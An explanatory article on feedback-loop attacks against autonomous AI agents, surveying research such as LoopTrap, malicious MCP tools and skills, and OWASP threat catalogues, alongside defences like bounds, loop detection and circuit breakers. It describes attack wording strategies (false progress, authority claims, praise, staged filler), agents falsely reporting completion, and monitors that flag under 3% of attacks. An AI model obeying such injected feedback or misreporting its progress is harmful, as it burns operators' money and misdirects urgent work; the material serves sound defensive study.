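# Feedback loop exploitation in autonomous AI agents: manipulated self-correction, loop detection and human circuit breakers

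## How AI agents use feedback to correct themselves, stop and escalate

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can search a database, edit a file or send a message, then act on the result. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and sort incoming work, often with nobody watching each step.

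Feedback is anything the agent reads after acting and uses to judge its work or the case it is handling, such as a tool's output, an error message, a customer's reply, a rating or a critique. An agent needs feedback to notice that a test failed or that it misunderstood a request. But an outsider who can write part of that feedback can influence whether the agent tries again, changes its answer, calls in a person or stops.

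### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives the example of an agent asked to fix failing tests in a program's login code. On its first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads the two relevant files. On the third turn, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which all pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in a sentence without requesting a tool, and the loop ends.

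After any result, an agent can continue with its plan, retry the same action, revise the plan, stop or escalate. Escalating means passing the case to a person, a more senior queue or another agent. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a hand-off to a specialist agent as an ordinary outcome of a turn, like a tool call or a final answer. A request for human approval pauses the run, which later resumes from the same state.

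Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the loop as a series of updates. At step t the agent receives an observation Oₜ and updates its memory:

Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

Here Zₜ₋₁ is the agent's previous reasoning and Eₜ₋₁ is the feedback from its last action. The model uses the new memory and the observation to produce reasoning Zₜ, and then an action Aₜ. The environment returns feedback Eₜ, which enters the next memory update. Because each memory builds on the one before, a false Eₜ can affect decisions beyond the next one. A feedback path is the route by which the result of one step influences a later step.

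Three early designs established this approach. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) has a model alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations, with a special action to finish the task. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds an outer loop in which the model writes down what went wrong after a failed attempt, keeps the note and tries again until an evaluator accepts the result. In *Self-Refine* (2023), a single model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it, with no extra training. A survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), covers later work that trains models to correct themselves by rewarding good corrections.

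Self-correction covers all of these. It means that the agent revises its plan, answer or assessment in response to feedback, including its own critique.

### Where feedback comes from and who can influence it

Tools supply much of an agent's feedback. The company that runs the agent usually controls the tool but may have little control over what it returns. A search tool returns pages that strangers wrote, and an error log can contain text that a user typed into a form. The operator of an outside service controls everything the service returns.

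Users give feedback directly, through replies, corrections and ratings. They control all of its content, as does anyone who can pose as them.

Feedback from other agents is harder to judge because it is second-hand. In Anthropic's software, a main agent can give part of a job to a subagent and receives only the subagent's final response. If the subagent relied on a false document, the main agent sees the conclusion but not the document.

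False material can shape an agent's critique of its own work, even though no outsider writes that critique, because the model writes it after reading the rest of its context. In the design by Shinn and colleagues, the model writes its lessons from the record of the attempt and the evaluator's score, so a wrong score can produce a lesson about a mistake that never happened.

The best-known way to abuse these channels is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads while working, such as a web page or a ticket. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced the attack and demonstrated it on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one body of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

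Manipulated feedback is feedback that an adversary has forged, altered, repeated or timed to change the agent's decisions. It need not contain any instruction, so a filter that looks only for hidden commands would miss a false error count or the same complaint sent from five accounts.

The attacker needs little access. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an outsider who can submit ordinary inputs, such as documents, issue reports and tickets, but cannot touch the agent's code or settings. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes someone who can change at least one outside source that the agent will read. This attacker cannot see the agent's instructions or watch it work, so they must prepare everything in advance.

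### How an agent decides that it has finished

The termination decision is the judgement that a task is finished and the loop should end. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines two ways it can go wrong. In a termination miss, the agent keeps acting after producing its final answer. In a premature termination, it stops before meeting the task's requirements.

Xu and colleagues distinguish three ways of making the decision:

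- The software asks the model whether the task is complete.
- The software reads a sign in the model's output, such as a set phrase or the absence of a further tool call.
- Something outside the model validates the result, for example a test, a comparison with a known answer or a person's approval.

The first two are the usual choice. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 widely used agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. Thirteen normally stop on a signal that the model generates, and three on a state that the software tracks. The documentation for the remaining one was unclear on this point. The team chose the frameworks for coverage, so the count is not an estimate for agents in general.

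Both methods depend on text that outsiders may have written. A model asked whether the task is finished answers from its context, which by then includes retrieved pages, customers' replies and tool output. Software that looks for a sign in the output applies its rule exactly, but whether the model requests another tool still depends on what it has read.

OpenHands, a coding agent that Wang and colleagues inspected, records a run as finished when the model replies with text and no tool call, even if the model stopped partway through the task. OpenHands has a separate status for stuck runs.

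GitHub's *The agent loop* distinguishes between the Copilot coding agent's loop ending and its task being complete. One signal always appears when the loop ends, while another appears only if the model declares the task complete. In the unattended "autopilot" mode, if the loop ends without that declaration, the software inserts a message telling the model that it has not finished and should keep working. Some agents therefore receive such messages routinely, which makes a forged one harder to recognise.

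A second model used as a judge gives limited protection against false results when it sees only the conversation. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a small model that reads the conversation after each turn and judges whether the user's goal is met, not yet met or impossible. The small model runs no commands and opens no files, so any false result in the conversation reaches both models. Developers can instead attach a script that performs the check itself.

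Models also misjudge their progress when no attacker is present. Wang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a set of tasks in which agents serve simulated customers. In one run, the model declared the job done when the customer's connection measured 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required 200. The team also had models label the stage of the task in every message to the customer, and compared the labels with the state of the simulated system. In telecom tasks, GPT-5.5 labelled 11.5% of mid-task checkpoints correctly and 87.3% of those after completion. The newer GPT-6 Astra got every mid-task label right but only 48.1% of those after completion, once the team had removed formatting that hid its labels. It did not report completion at any of the 18 checkpoints after it had handed a case to a person. The labels did not control the loop, so these figures measure how accurately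 the models reported their progress, not how long they ran. A model that is slow to report completion already errs in the direction that an attacker trying to prolong the task would want.

Context can also have the opposite effect. In a separate, scripted test across nine models, the same team removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task had not advanced.

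External validation is more reliable than the agent's own judgment that it has finished, within limits. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, built a checker that accepts "complete" only when every required claim in the answer traces back to a recorded tool result and a recalculation gives the same value. The checker approved none of 288 snapshots of artificial tasks, each with a planted fault that should have kept the agent working. Accepting the agent's completion signal without checking it let 252 through, as did asking the model to check itself. A language model that reviewed the full record approved 56, but it also withheld approval from 18 of 36 sound results.

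However, the checker relies on an accurate record. Liu notes that malicious software between the tools and the record could fabricate a consistent set of results, which the checker would accept. External validation therefore replaces trust in the model with trust in the evidence, which still has to be protected.

### A support ticket from arrival to closure

A company that sells accounting software might use an agent to triage its support and incident tickets. The agent can request more data, raise a ticket's priority and page the engineer on call, which means sending them an urgent alert. A normal case might run as follows.

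1. A customer reports that invoice exports are failing. The agent reads the ticket and assigns normal priority. This is its urgency judgement: an estimate of how serious the case is and how soon it needs action.
2. The agent queries the monitoring system, which shows a small rise in export errors. It asks the customer when the trouble began and how many people it affects.
3. The customer replies that nobody in the finance office can export, and that invoices are due at noon. The agent raises the priority and pages the engineer.
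4. The engineer reverses a faulty configuration change and adds a note to the ticket.
5. The agent runs a test export, which succeeds, and asks the customer to confirm. The customer does. The agent closes the ticket and the loop ends.

False feedback could enter at every step. The ticket and the replies are the easiest places, since anyone with a customer account can write there and could exaggerate the problem, play it down or include an injected instruction. An outsider probably cannot edit the monitoring data, but could send faulty requests to raise the error count. The count would be accurate, but the agent could be misled about the cause. If the ticket system accepts notes by email, someone might forge a note from the engineer. At the last step, a false reply of "still broken" keeps the agent working, while a false "all fixed" could lead it to close the ticket early. The test export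 protects against early closure only if the agent gives the test more weight than the reply.

These manipulations do two kinds of harm. The first is lost availability: the agent, or the people who review its cases, are too busy to do other work. The attacker in Xu and colleagues' study wants only this and does not aim to change the agent's final answer. A natural measure is step amplification, the number of steps taken under attack divided by the number taken without it. If a ticket normally takes 8 steps and an attacker stretches it to 24, the amplification is 3. Hou and colleagues add other effects of endless loops, including larger model bills and repeated side effects in outside systems. The triage agent, for example, could page the same engineer again and again.

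The second harm is lost integrity, where the agent makes the wrong decision. For example, it might leave a real outage at normal priority or close a ticket while the exports still fail. Step amplification does not measure this harm, since a wrongly closed ticket may take fewer steps than usual. Some attacks cause both harms. A false emergency, for instance, is a wrong judgement of urgency that also takes the engineer away from real emergencies.

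### Limits, checks and circuit breakers

The simplest defence is a bound, which is a limit on steps, retries, time, money or escalations that is enforced outside the model. Anthropic's software sets no limit on turns or spending by default, though the company recommends a budget for agents in production. Hou and colleagues count a bound as effective only if it covers the feedback path that repeats. In one mode of Anthropic's software, a message still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit starts a new turn, and the count begins again. A triage agent built that way could stay within its limit on every run and still work on the same ticket all day if replies kept arriving.

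Reaching a limit also doesn't show that the work is done. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several independent exit conditions, including a cap of typically 20 to 50 steps, and counts a run as successful only when the goal is verified as met.

Loop detection means recognising that an agent is repeating itself or working without progress. Agents have needed it from the start. Yao and colleagues found that their agents often repeated earlier thoughts and actions and could not break out of the loop. In a household simulation, Shinn and colleagues made the agent stop and reflect if it took the same action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions in all.

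A feedback integrity check examines where feedback came from, whether anyone altered it, and whether independent evidence supports it. For the triage agent, this could mean confirming that the repair note came from the engineer's own account and then running the test export anyway.

A circuit breaker is a control outside the model that halts an activity when a set condition occurs and keeps it halted until a reset rule allows it to resume. For example, it could block all further pages about a ticket after the third in an hour. A plain step limit, by contrast, ends one run but lets the next begin. A human circuit breaker is one that a person can trip or that only a person can reset. Researchers also use the name "circuit breaker" for a method of training models to interrupt their own harmful output, which changes the model itself.

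## Threat models: how false feedback changes an agent's decisions

An attacker can manipulate an agent's decisions by influencing one source it reads, without access to the agent's model, code or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

### What the attacker needs

An attacker could get that influence by controlling a web page that search engines index, editing a public document or compromising an outside service that the agent queries, according to Xu and colleagues. An attacker could also publish a plugin and wait for people to install it. In Xu and colleagues' study, the attacker also knows what type of task the agent does, such as coding.

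In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) consider a stronger attacker, who controls the results of a tool the operator has already approved. The tool's address, name and description stay the same, so a list of permitted tools offers no protection. The attacker sees each request that reaches the tool and can tailor the next result to it, but cannot change the user's task, read the whole conversation or alter the budget.

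A customer writing to a triage agent has a similar advantage. The agent's questions show what it is unsure about, and the customer can answer accordingly.

The difficulty of the attack depends on how the developer built the agent. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) judge it most feasible where agents find outside tools through the tools' public descriptions, or where users can add documents to the agent's knowledge base. They rate agents that search the web as moderately exposed and closed systems with a fixed set of interfaces as less exposed.

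Knowing how an agent works still helps an attacker. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year of attacks by the company's red team, which breaks into systems to find their weaknesses. Many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on first learning details such as the names of the agent's tools or the rules for when it asks a person for approval. The team often got these details by asking the agent.

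Researchers have not settled on a name for the problem. Xu and colleagues call an attack on the termination decision "termination poisoning". Zhang and colleagues write about "denial of wallet", in which the victim pays for the extra processing. Zhan and colleagues call any attack that falsifies tool results "adversarial environmental injection". Microsoft uses "session context contamination" for data that an attacker introduces early in a session to bias later steps, without any single step setting off an alarm. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* describes another classification, which includes "systemic traps" built from falsified data and "human-in-the-loop traps" that exploit approval fatigue. These terms overlap, so the same attack could be session context contamination, which describes its route, and denial of wallet, which describes its cost.

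### OWASP's threat catalogues

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes lists of software security risks that many companies use as checklists. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations now in version 1.1, lists 17 threats to agents, with short attack scenarios for most of them.

In a "reflection loop trap", an attacker exploits an agent's self-correction by triggering endless or excessively deep self-analysis, which uses up resources and keeps the agent from deciding in time. A triage agent might keep re-examining its priority rating for one ticket while the rest of the queue waits. OWASP classifies this as goal manipulation, along with attacks on an agent's self-improvement. If the agent learns from past cases, an attacker can feed it misleading ones that gradually change its later decisions, so the harm outlasts the original ticket.

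Resource overload covers attacks that exhaust an agent's computing power, memory or outside services. OWASP considers agents particularly vulnerable because they can start tasks and further processes without a person watching. In one scenario, an attacker floods an agent with requests that trigger calls to an outside service. The calls use up the agent's quota, which blocks legitimate users and leaves the operator with a large bill.

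Another threat, overwhelming the human in the loop, targets the people who review an agent's work. The attacker generates too many review requests, or adds false time pressure, until reviewers approve requests without proper scrutiny. Microsoft's red team exploited failures of human approval more consistently than any other weakness, partly by wearing reviewers down.

Two of OWASP's scenarios for multi-agent systems involve escalation. In a "delegation loop", the attacker repeatedly escalates a request between agents that depend on each other, until the system wrongly grants it higher access because it assumes another agent has already checked it. In "task saturation", a stream of high-priority tasks creates a backlog that keeps security agents from dealing with real threats.

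OWASP (2025) also published a shorter list that December, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Its eighth entry is cascading failures, in which one fault or malicious event spreads across linked agents and does more harm as each one acts on it. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* reports that the symptoms include feedback loops that trigger repeated unsafe actions.

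Sotiropoulos (2026), a co-lead of the OWASP group behind the list, gives an example from network defence in *Agentic Security*. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents accept its alert as authoritative and automatically isolate parts of the network and shut down services. The outage would be the same whether the false alert came from an attacker or from the detection agent's own error.

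These catalogues are useful for working out what could go wrong with a particular agent, but they contain little information about how likely it is. OWASP's announcement of the Top 10 (2025) presents all ten risks as having already happened to early adopters. It names one incident for memory poisoning and another for rogue agents, but none for cascading failures.

### Why agents accept false feedback

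*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) locates much of the weakness in the step where an agent observes the world. OODA stands for observe, orient, decide, act, a sequence that US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. For Boyd, getting inside an opponent's loop meant acting faster than the opponent could. An attacker who writes what an agent reads gets inside its loop more literally, by supplying its observations. Running the loop faster does not help, and it leaves the agent less time to check those observations.

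Raghavan and Schneier write that "the observation layer lacks authentication and integrity." Authentication would establish who sent a message, and integrity would establish that nobody had altered it. Boyd's pilots had some protection because deceiving a radar took stealth or jamming equipment, whereas anyone can write that a server is down. If an agent summarises a long conversation to save space, the summary may also preserve false material.

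Raghavan and Schneier's argument is about design, and they offer no measurements. It seems too pessimistic for agents with narrow jobs, where checks like the triage agent's test export are possible. However, authentication cannot establish that a message is true, because a real customer can log in and lie about the severity of a fault. They recognise this gap and call for ways to verify meaning and context as well as data.

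Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, survey agents that use feedback in ordinary language to improve their work. They argue that adversarial feedback amounts to manipulating the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action based on what it has seen. Because developers build these agents to adjust their actions in response to feedback, whoever controls the feedback has some control over what the agents do next.

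Tayal and colleagues distinguish feedback that an agent uses during a task from feedback that developers use in training. False feedback in training changes the model itself, and therefore its policy in the strict sense, so it affects all later work. False feedback during a task leaves the model unchanged, and its effect normally ends with the task unless the agent stores the feedback. An attacker can still change the agent's decision during the task, because the agent applies the same rule to false information.

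### Counting one report three times

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this could happen to the triage agent. Suppose that 5% of tickets are urgent, and that the agent escalates any ticket it estimates has more than a 25% chance of being urgent. Suppose also that a report of serious trouble is three times as likely when the ticket is urgent as when it is not.

The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The starting odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 3, so after n reports:

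odds = 3ⁿ / 19

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

Suppose one customer account sends three messages, each claiming serious trouble. If the agent counts them as independent reports, it estimates a 59% chance that the ticket is urgent and escalates it. But someone who exaggerates once will probably do it again, so the second and third messages add very little evidence. If the agent counts all three as one report, it estimates 14% and leaves the ticket at normal priority.

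| What the agent counts | Odds | Chance of urgency | Does it escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 19 | 5% | No |
| Three messages as one report | 3 to 19 | 14% | No |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 19 | 32% | Yes |
| Three messages as three reports | 27 to 19 | 59% | Yes |
| Those three, plus its own escalation | 81 to 19 | 81% | Yes |

With these numbers, two messages would be enough, provided the agent treats them as independent.

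In the last row, the agent adds to its own error. It escalates the ticket and records the escalation. On its next pass, it reads that record as a fourth report and becomes 81% confident, although it has learned nothing new. If it made the same mistake again, its confidence would reach 93%. OWASP describes a similar effect under "cascading hallucinations", where an agent reinforces a false claim through reflection, self-critique or memory.

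Even the 14% is too high if the customer is lying. A liar sends the same message whether or not the ticket is urgent, so the message is no evidence of urgency and the chance should stay at 5%. But trusting customers less in general does not make up for counting the three messages as independent. Suppose honest customers report serious trouble in 60% of urgent cases and 20% of others, and one sender in ten is an attacker who always reports it. Each message should then multiply the odds of urgency by about 2.3 instead of 3. An agent that used 2.3 but still counted the three messages as independent would reach 39% and escalate.

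The opposite mistake is also harmful. If three unrelated customers report the same fault, 59% is the right estimate, and an agent that merged their messages would leave a probable outage at normal priority.

### Loop gain

Loop gain, g, is used here to mean the average number of further passes that each pass through the loop triggers. For example, when the triage agent asks a customer a question, the reply may start another pass, which may lead to another question.

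The original pass triggers g more on average, those trigger g², and so on. If g is below 1, the expected total is:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

This gives 2 passes when g is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. When g is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite, so the operator cannot budget for an average run, though some runs may still end quickly.

A small increase in g has a much larger effect on the expected number of passes when g is close to 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the expected total from 2 passes to about 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20.

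An attacker who only adds false evidence has to keep supplying it. Suppose the gain g, the average number of further passes each pass triggers, is 0.5, and each forged message starts a new pass. Ten messages then produce an expected 20 passes, and the extra work dies down soon after the messages stop. Another attacker might raise the gain by convincing the agent that every answer needs a further check. If g rises to 0.9, each new message, including those from honest customers, leads to an expected 10 passes instead of 2, even if the attacker sends nothing more. Discarding duplicate messages would help against the forgeries but would not stop the excessive checking. A limit on passes would contain the work in both cases but could leave a wrong urgency judgement in place.

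Some attacks lead an agent to treat its own escalation as new evidence. The agent then becomes more confident with each pass and may also become more likely to start another.

Longer runs also cost more per pass if the agent keeps its earlier results, because the model has to process them again each time. Zhang and colleagues give the total input over N calls to the model as:

N × P + [N(N − 1) / 2] × T

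P is the length of the initial prompt and T is the average length of a tool result. Both are measured in tokens, the fragments of text by which providers usually charge. If P is 2,000 and T is 1,000, two calls process 5,000 tokens and ten calls process 65,000, so five times as many calls require 13 times as much input.

The urgency calculation and the gain model don't measure how often real agents behave this way. Language models may not weigh evidence by multiplying odds, and a real agent's gain may change during a run. Estimating the gain requires tracing in the logs which passes set off which others, because a count of steps is not enough. For example, the average step amplification of 3.57 that Xu and colleagues measured would fit either a rise in g from 0.5 to 0.86 or an unchanged g with 3.57 times as many starting events. Zhang and colleagues say they did not assess how common their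 attack is or why anyone would attempt it.

Zhan and colleagues provide some experimental evidence on whether false beliefs and wasted effort are separate weaknesses. They tested agents built on five models from 2024 in more than 11,000 runs. In some runs, they mixed false passages into search results and measured how often the agent gave a wrong verdict on a claim. In others, they planted fake academic papers in a citation network, with references that led in circles or to dead ends, and measured how often the agent entered the trap.

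When false passages made up half the search results, GPT-4o was wrong in 58% of the verdicts it gave, and it entered the citation traps in about 95% of runs. The corresponding rates were 36% and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 76% and 96% for Qwen2.5. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the two weaknesses are independent. These rates only weakly support that conclusion, because Claude was the most resistant to both attacks and Qwen the least, if we exclude Llama 3, which rarely followed references far enough for a fair test. But the mechanisms do differ, since a circle of references can use up an agent's steps even if the agent believes nothing in the papers.

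## Experiments that keep an agent from finishing

Researchers have made agents do from two to several hundred times the normal work on a task. The range is wide partly because the teams counted different things, such as steps, tokens and tool calls, and set very different limits on how long an agent could run.

### Early attacks made agents fail

Agents sometimes repeat an action until they run out of permitted steps, even when nobody is attacking them. *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tried to cause this failure deliberately. Its first version was released in July 2024, so the models it tested are now old.

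The team added text to the user's request that told the agent to keep repeating its previous action. They ran 144 test cases in which a language model simulated the tools. Agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 15.3% of the tasks normally and 59.4% under attack. The failure rate rose from 9.1% to 32.1% for GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% for Claude 2. Across all their experiments, the team reports failure rates above 80% in several scenarios.

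Adding noise to the request caused far fewer failures. Paraphrasing the request or swapping some of its characters barely changed the failure rates, and adding a computer-generated string raised Claude 2's rate only to 20%. This suggests that the agents failed because they obeyed the injected instruction, not because the request confused them. One weakness of the experiment is that the agents judged whether they had failed, but the researchers checked a sample by hand and found errors in only about 2% of cases.

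Users soon notice when an agent fails. This is also a drawback of a newer attack, described in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), on agents that write code to call their tools. A tool's description tells the agent to follow every database connection with a step that breaks it. The agent's code fails, so the agent rewrites it, follows the same description and fails again. The user never gets a result.

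In most later studies, the attacker tries to make the agent take far longer to finish the task, rather than stop it from finishing. The attacks come through web pages and tools instead of the user's request, and the researchers measure extra work instead of failures.

### LoopTrap: attacking the decision to stop

Xu and colleagues tested whether text in an agent's working material could distort its decision about when to stop. They ran eight models on 60 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires agents to search the web, read files and combine what they find. Software simulated the tools by generating plausible results for each question, so that dead links and changing web pages would not affect the number of steps. The team measured how long the agents worked but did not measure whether their answers were right.

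They wrote ten attack strategies in four families:

- Three misrepresent progress, by moving the target, adding new stages or presenting the work as almost complete.
- Three rely on biases familiar from human psychology, namely deference to authority, reluctance to waste past effort and conformity.
- Two change the structure of the task, either by demanding checks of earlier checks or by making subtasks depend on each other in a circle.
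- Two offer rewards, in the form of praise for continuing or a score that is never high enough.

The team adapted each strategy to each question and ran every combination five times, for 3,000 runs per model. On average, the agents took 2.33 times their normal number of steps. Praise increased the number of steps the most, to 2.71 times normal, and circular subtasks increased it the least, to 1.99 times.

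The team then built LoopTrap, a program that adapts its attack to the target. It first asks the target four trivial questions, with and without injected text. GPT-4o, for example, normally named the largest ocean in two steps, but took eight when the injected text told it to verify its own verification. LoopTrap uses these results to choose a strategy, writes three versions of the attack and tries the one it rates highest. If that fails, it examines what the agent did and revises the text. It also saves successful attacks to reuse on later tasks.

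LoopTrap made agents take an average of 3.57 times the normal number of steps, and up to 25 times. Token use rose to 3.93 times normal.

| Model | Steps under fixed attacks | Steps under LoopTrap | LoopTrap success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50× | 3.87× | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 3.36× | 4.07× | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.08× | 3.73× | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08× | 4.22× | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95× | 2.49× | 81.7% |
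| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74× | 4.31× | 88.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73× | 3.34× | 86.7% |
| GLM-5 | 1.31× | 2.61× | 71.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro was among the models most resistant to fixed attacks, but LoopTrap prolonged its work more than any other model's. A company that tested only fixed attacks would have badly overestimated the model's resistance. The ranking under fixed attacks is somewhat uncertain, because one passage in the paper lists GPT-4o as the most susceptible model and Gemini 3 Pro as the least, which contradicts the detailed results.

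Models also responded differently to the same kind of text. Kimi K2 Thinking took 2.8 times as many steps as normal when the text claimed authority, but slightly fewer than normal when the text demanded checks of earlier checks. Grok 4 took 3.86 times as many steps as normal when the text demanded those checks.

Attacks written for a specific question worked better than generic ones. In one example, GPT-4o normally took six steps to find which two Southeast Asian countries have the capitals furthest apart. A generic attack added one step. LoopTrap's version mentioned the capitals and the distances between them, and the agent took 24 steps. It searched six websites for a table of distances, gave up, calculated the distances from coordinates and then gave the same answer as before.

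### Why checkable answers helped

Claims of authority multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics questions. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to an agent's ability to confirm a mathematical answer by objective criteria, which gives it a reason to stop that does not depend on the content of any web page. On a history question, there is always another source to consult, so a demand for more thorough research seems reasonable.

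This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Only eight of the 60 tasks were mathematical. The researchers also say scientific research is vulnerable because it is open-ended, but praise, their most effective strategy overall, multiplied the steps on science questions by only 1.68. Experiments with malicious tools, described below, found severe effects on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

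### What the 86.3% success rate means

Xu and colleagues report that LoopTrap succeeded on 86.3% of agent-task combinations. This does not mean that a single planted web page has an 86.3% chance of working.

An attack counted as a success if the agent took at least twice its normal number of steps, which can be a small amount of extra work. For example, GPT-4o normally answered one baseball question in four steps, and an attack that made it take ten counted as a success.

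LoopTrap also had many chances. It could make 20 episodes of attacks on each task, with up to three attempts in each episode, and one success was enough for the task to count as broken. Repetition on this scale can turn a weak attack into a high success rate. If each episode had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

LoopTrap did better than that, having already broken 79% of the tasks after five episodes. But the calculation shows why the final figure is a poor guide to any one attempt.

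The closest result to a single attempt comes from a comparison in which the team used only the best fixed strategy for each model. This strategy broke 71.7% of the tasks in the first episode, and the other 19 episodes did not raise that figure. However, the team had already tried all ten strategies on the same 60 tasks to find the best one, and a real attacker would rarely have that information.

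LoopTrap also requires more access than the attacker is supposed to have. Xu and colleagues assume the attacker cannot watch the agent work, but LoopTrap revises its text after each failure by reading a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. A real attacker would have to practise on a copy of the agent and then plant the finished text. This is feasible for an agent that anyone can download or buy, but much harder for one that a company built for its own use.

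### Tools that prolong the work

An attacker can reach an agent more reliably through a malicious tool than through a web page, which the agent may never open. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets anyone offer tools to an agent. The model chooses a tool by reading its description and then reads the tool's output, both of which the tool's owner controls.

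In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned ordinary tool servers into malicious ones by changing the text the model sees and delaying the result. The server presents the task as a procedure with several stages. At each stage, the agent must send a long filler text, and the server repeats the request if the agent shortens it. The server returns the genuine result only after the last stage. A search program refined the wording to increase resource use, keeping only versions that still let the agent complete the task.

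The team tested six models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and GLM-4.5-Air, on 464 requests that each needed one tool. Under attack, the models wrote between 66 and 658 times as much text as normal. Mistral Large had the largest increase, from an average of 87 tokens per request on one benchmark to 57,255, partly because it normally wrote so little. The number of tool calls rose far less because the attack had a budget of about six per request, so an operator who counted only steps would have seen little wrong.

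The experiment ran in a simulator with prepared tool results. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar staged procedure in a working installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They put the procedure in a skill, a package of instructions and code that users install to teach the agent a new task. They ran the agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the providers' ordinary paid interfaces.

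The increases were much smaller. The agents processed 2.7 to 16.4 times as much input as they did for a normal request. At list prices, the most demanding version raised the cost of a request to Gemini from about 2 cents to 29 cents.

These agents could run code, which partly explains the difference. DeepSeek soon wrote a short script to produce the filler text instead of composing it token by token, and Gemini did the same after a few attempts. The scripts reduced output, but the models still had to reprocess the conversation on every extra turn. DeepSeek used about 2.8 times its normal input at all three levels of difficulty.

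In the most demanding version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used five times its normal input and still did not return the expected result. Counting only correct answers would have made this look like a failed attack, although the victim would have paid about a dollar for a request that normally cost 19 cents.

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, used simpler tools and mixed them with many harmless ones. Their 14 malicious tools prompted repetition, sent the agent back to earlier stages of its work or suggested side tasks. No single request looked unreasonable, but together they caused the agent to loop.

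In a general-purpose agent with 100 harmless tools, token use rose by up to 14.6 times. In Qwen-Code, a real coding assistant, the average increase ranged from 5.5 times for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 142 times for MiniMax-M2. The coding test used only seven problems, all of which the models could normally solve. On one of them, GLM-4.6 used 971 times its normal number of tokens. Some runs reached their limits before producing an answer.

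In most comparisons, agents with both harmless and malicious tools used at least as many extra tokens as agents with only malicious ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that harmless calls between the malicious ones made the repetition harder to recognise. They also tried NoWait, which shortens a model's reasoning by suppressing words that prompt it to think again. It did not reliably help, because it shortens each step without reducing the number of steps.

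Accuracy depended on the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models stayed close to their normal scores while using up to 10.8 times as many tokens. On HumanEval, a programming test, three models' accuracy fell below 10%. Three also lost more than 30 percentage points on a mathematics competition.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that checkable answers protect an agent. Lee and colleagues argue that programming and mathematics involve repeated checks, each of which gives a malicious tool another chance to redirect the agent. The results could fit together if checking helps only when the agent does it independently. The agent can then use its own test to decide when to stop, whereas a tool that does the checking can always request another round.

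### Why a correct answer hides the attack

Users and companies usually judge an agent by its results. If the answer is right, the user has no reason to complain, and an automatic test that compares answers will pass. The attack shows up in the bill, the delay and the record of tool calls, which few people check after a successful task.

To test whether automatic monitors could detect the attack, Zhou and colleagues asked the model itself whether its behaviour looked suspicious, and gave the full record of each run to two models trained to detect unsafe content. Each method flagged less than 3% of the attacks. The same monitors often caught an older attack that distracts a model with unrelated puzzles. Zhou and colleagues say the newer attack was harder to detect because the extra calls looked like a required part of the task and contained nothing harmful. A filter for unusual text also missed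 the attack, because its wording was more predictable than that of some genuine tool descriptions.

The attack sometimes made answers worse. In 76% to 96% of attacked runs, the agent followed the prolonged procedure and still answered correctly, compared with normal success rates of 84% to 100%. The gap was at most 19 percentage points, which a company might notice over thousands of requests but probably not in one. The attack also slowed other work on the same machines by about half, so unrelated customers might be the first to complain.

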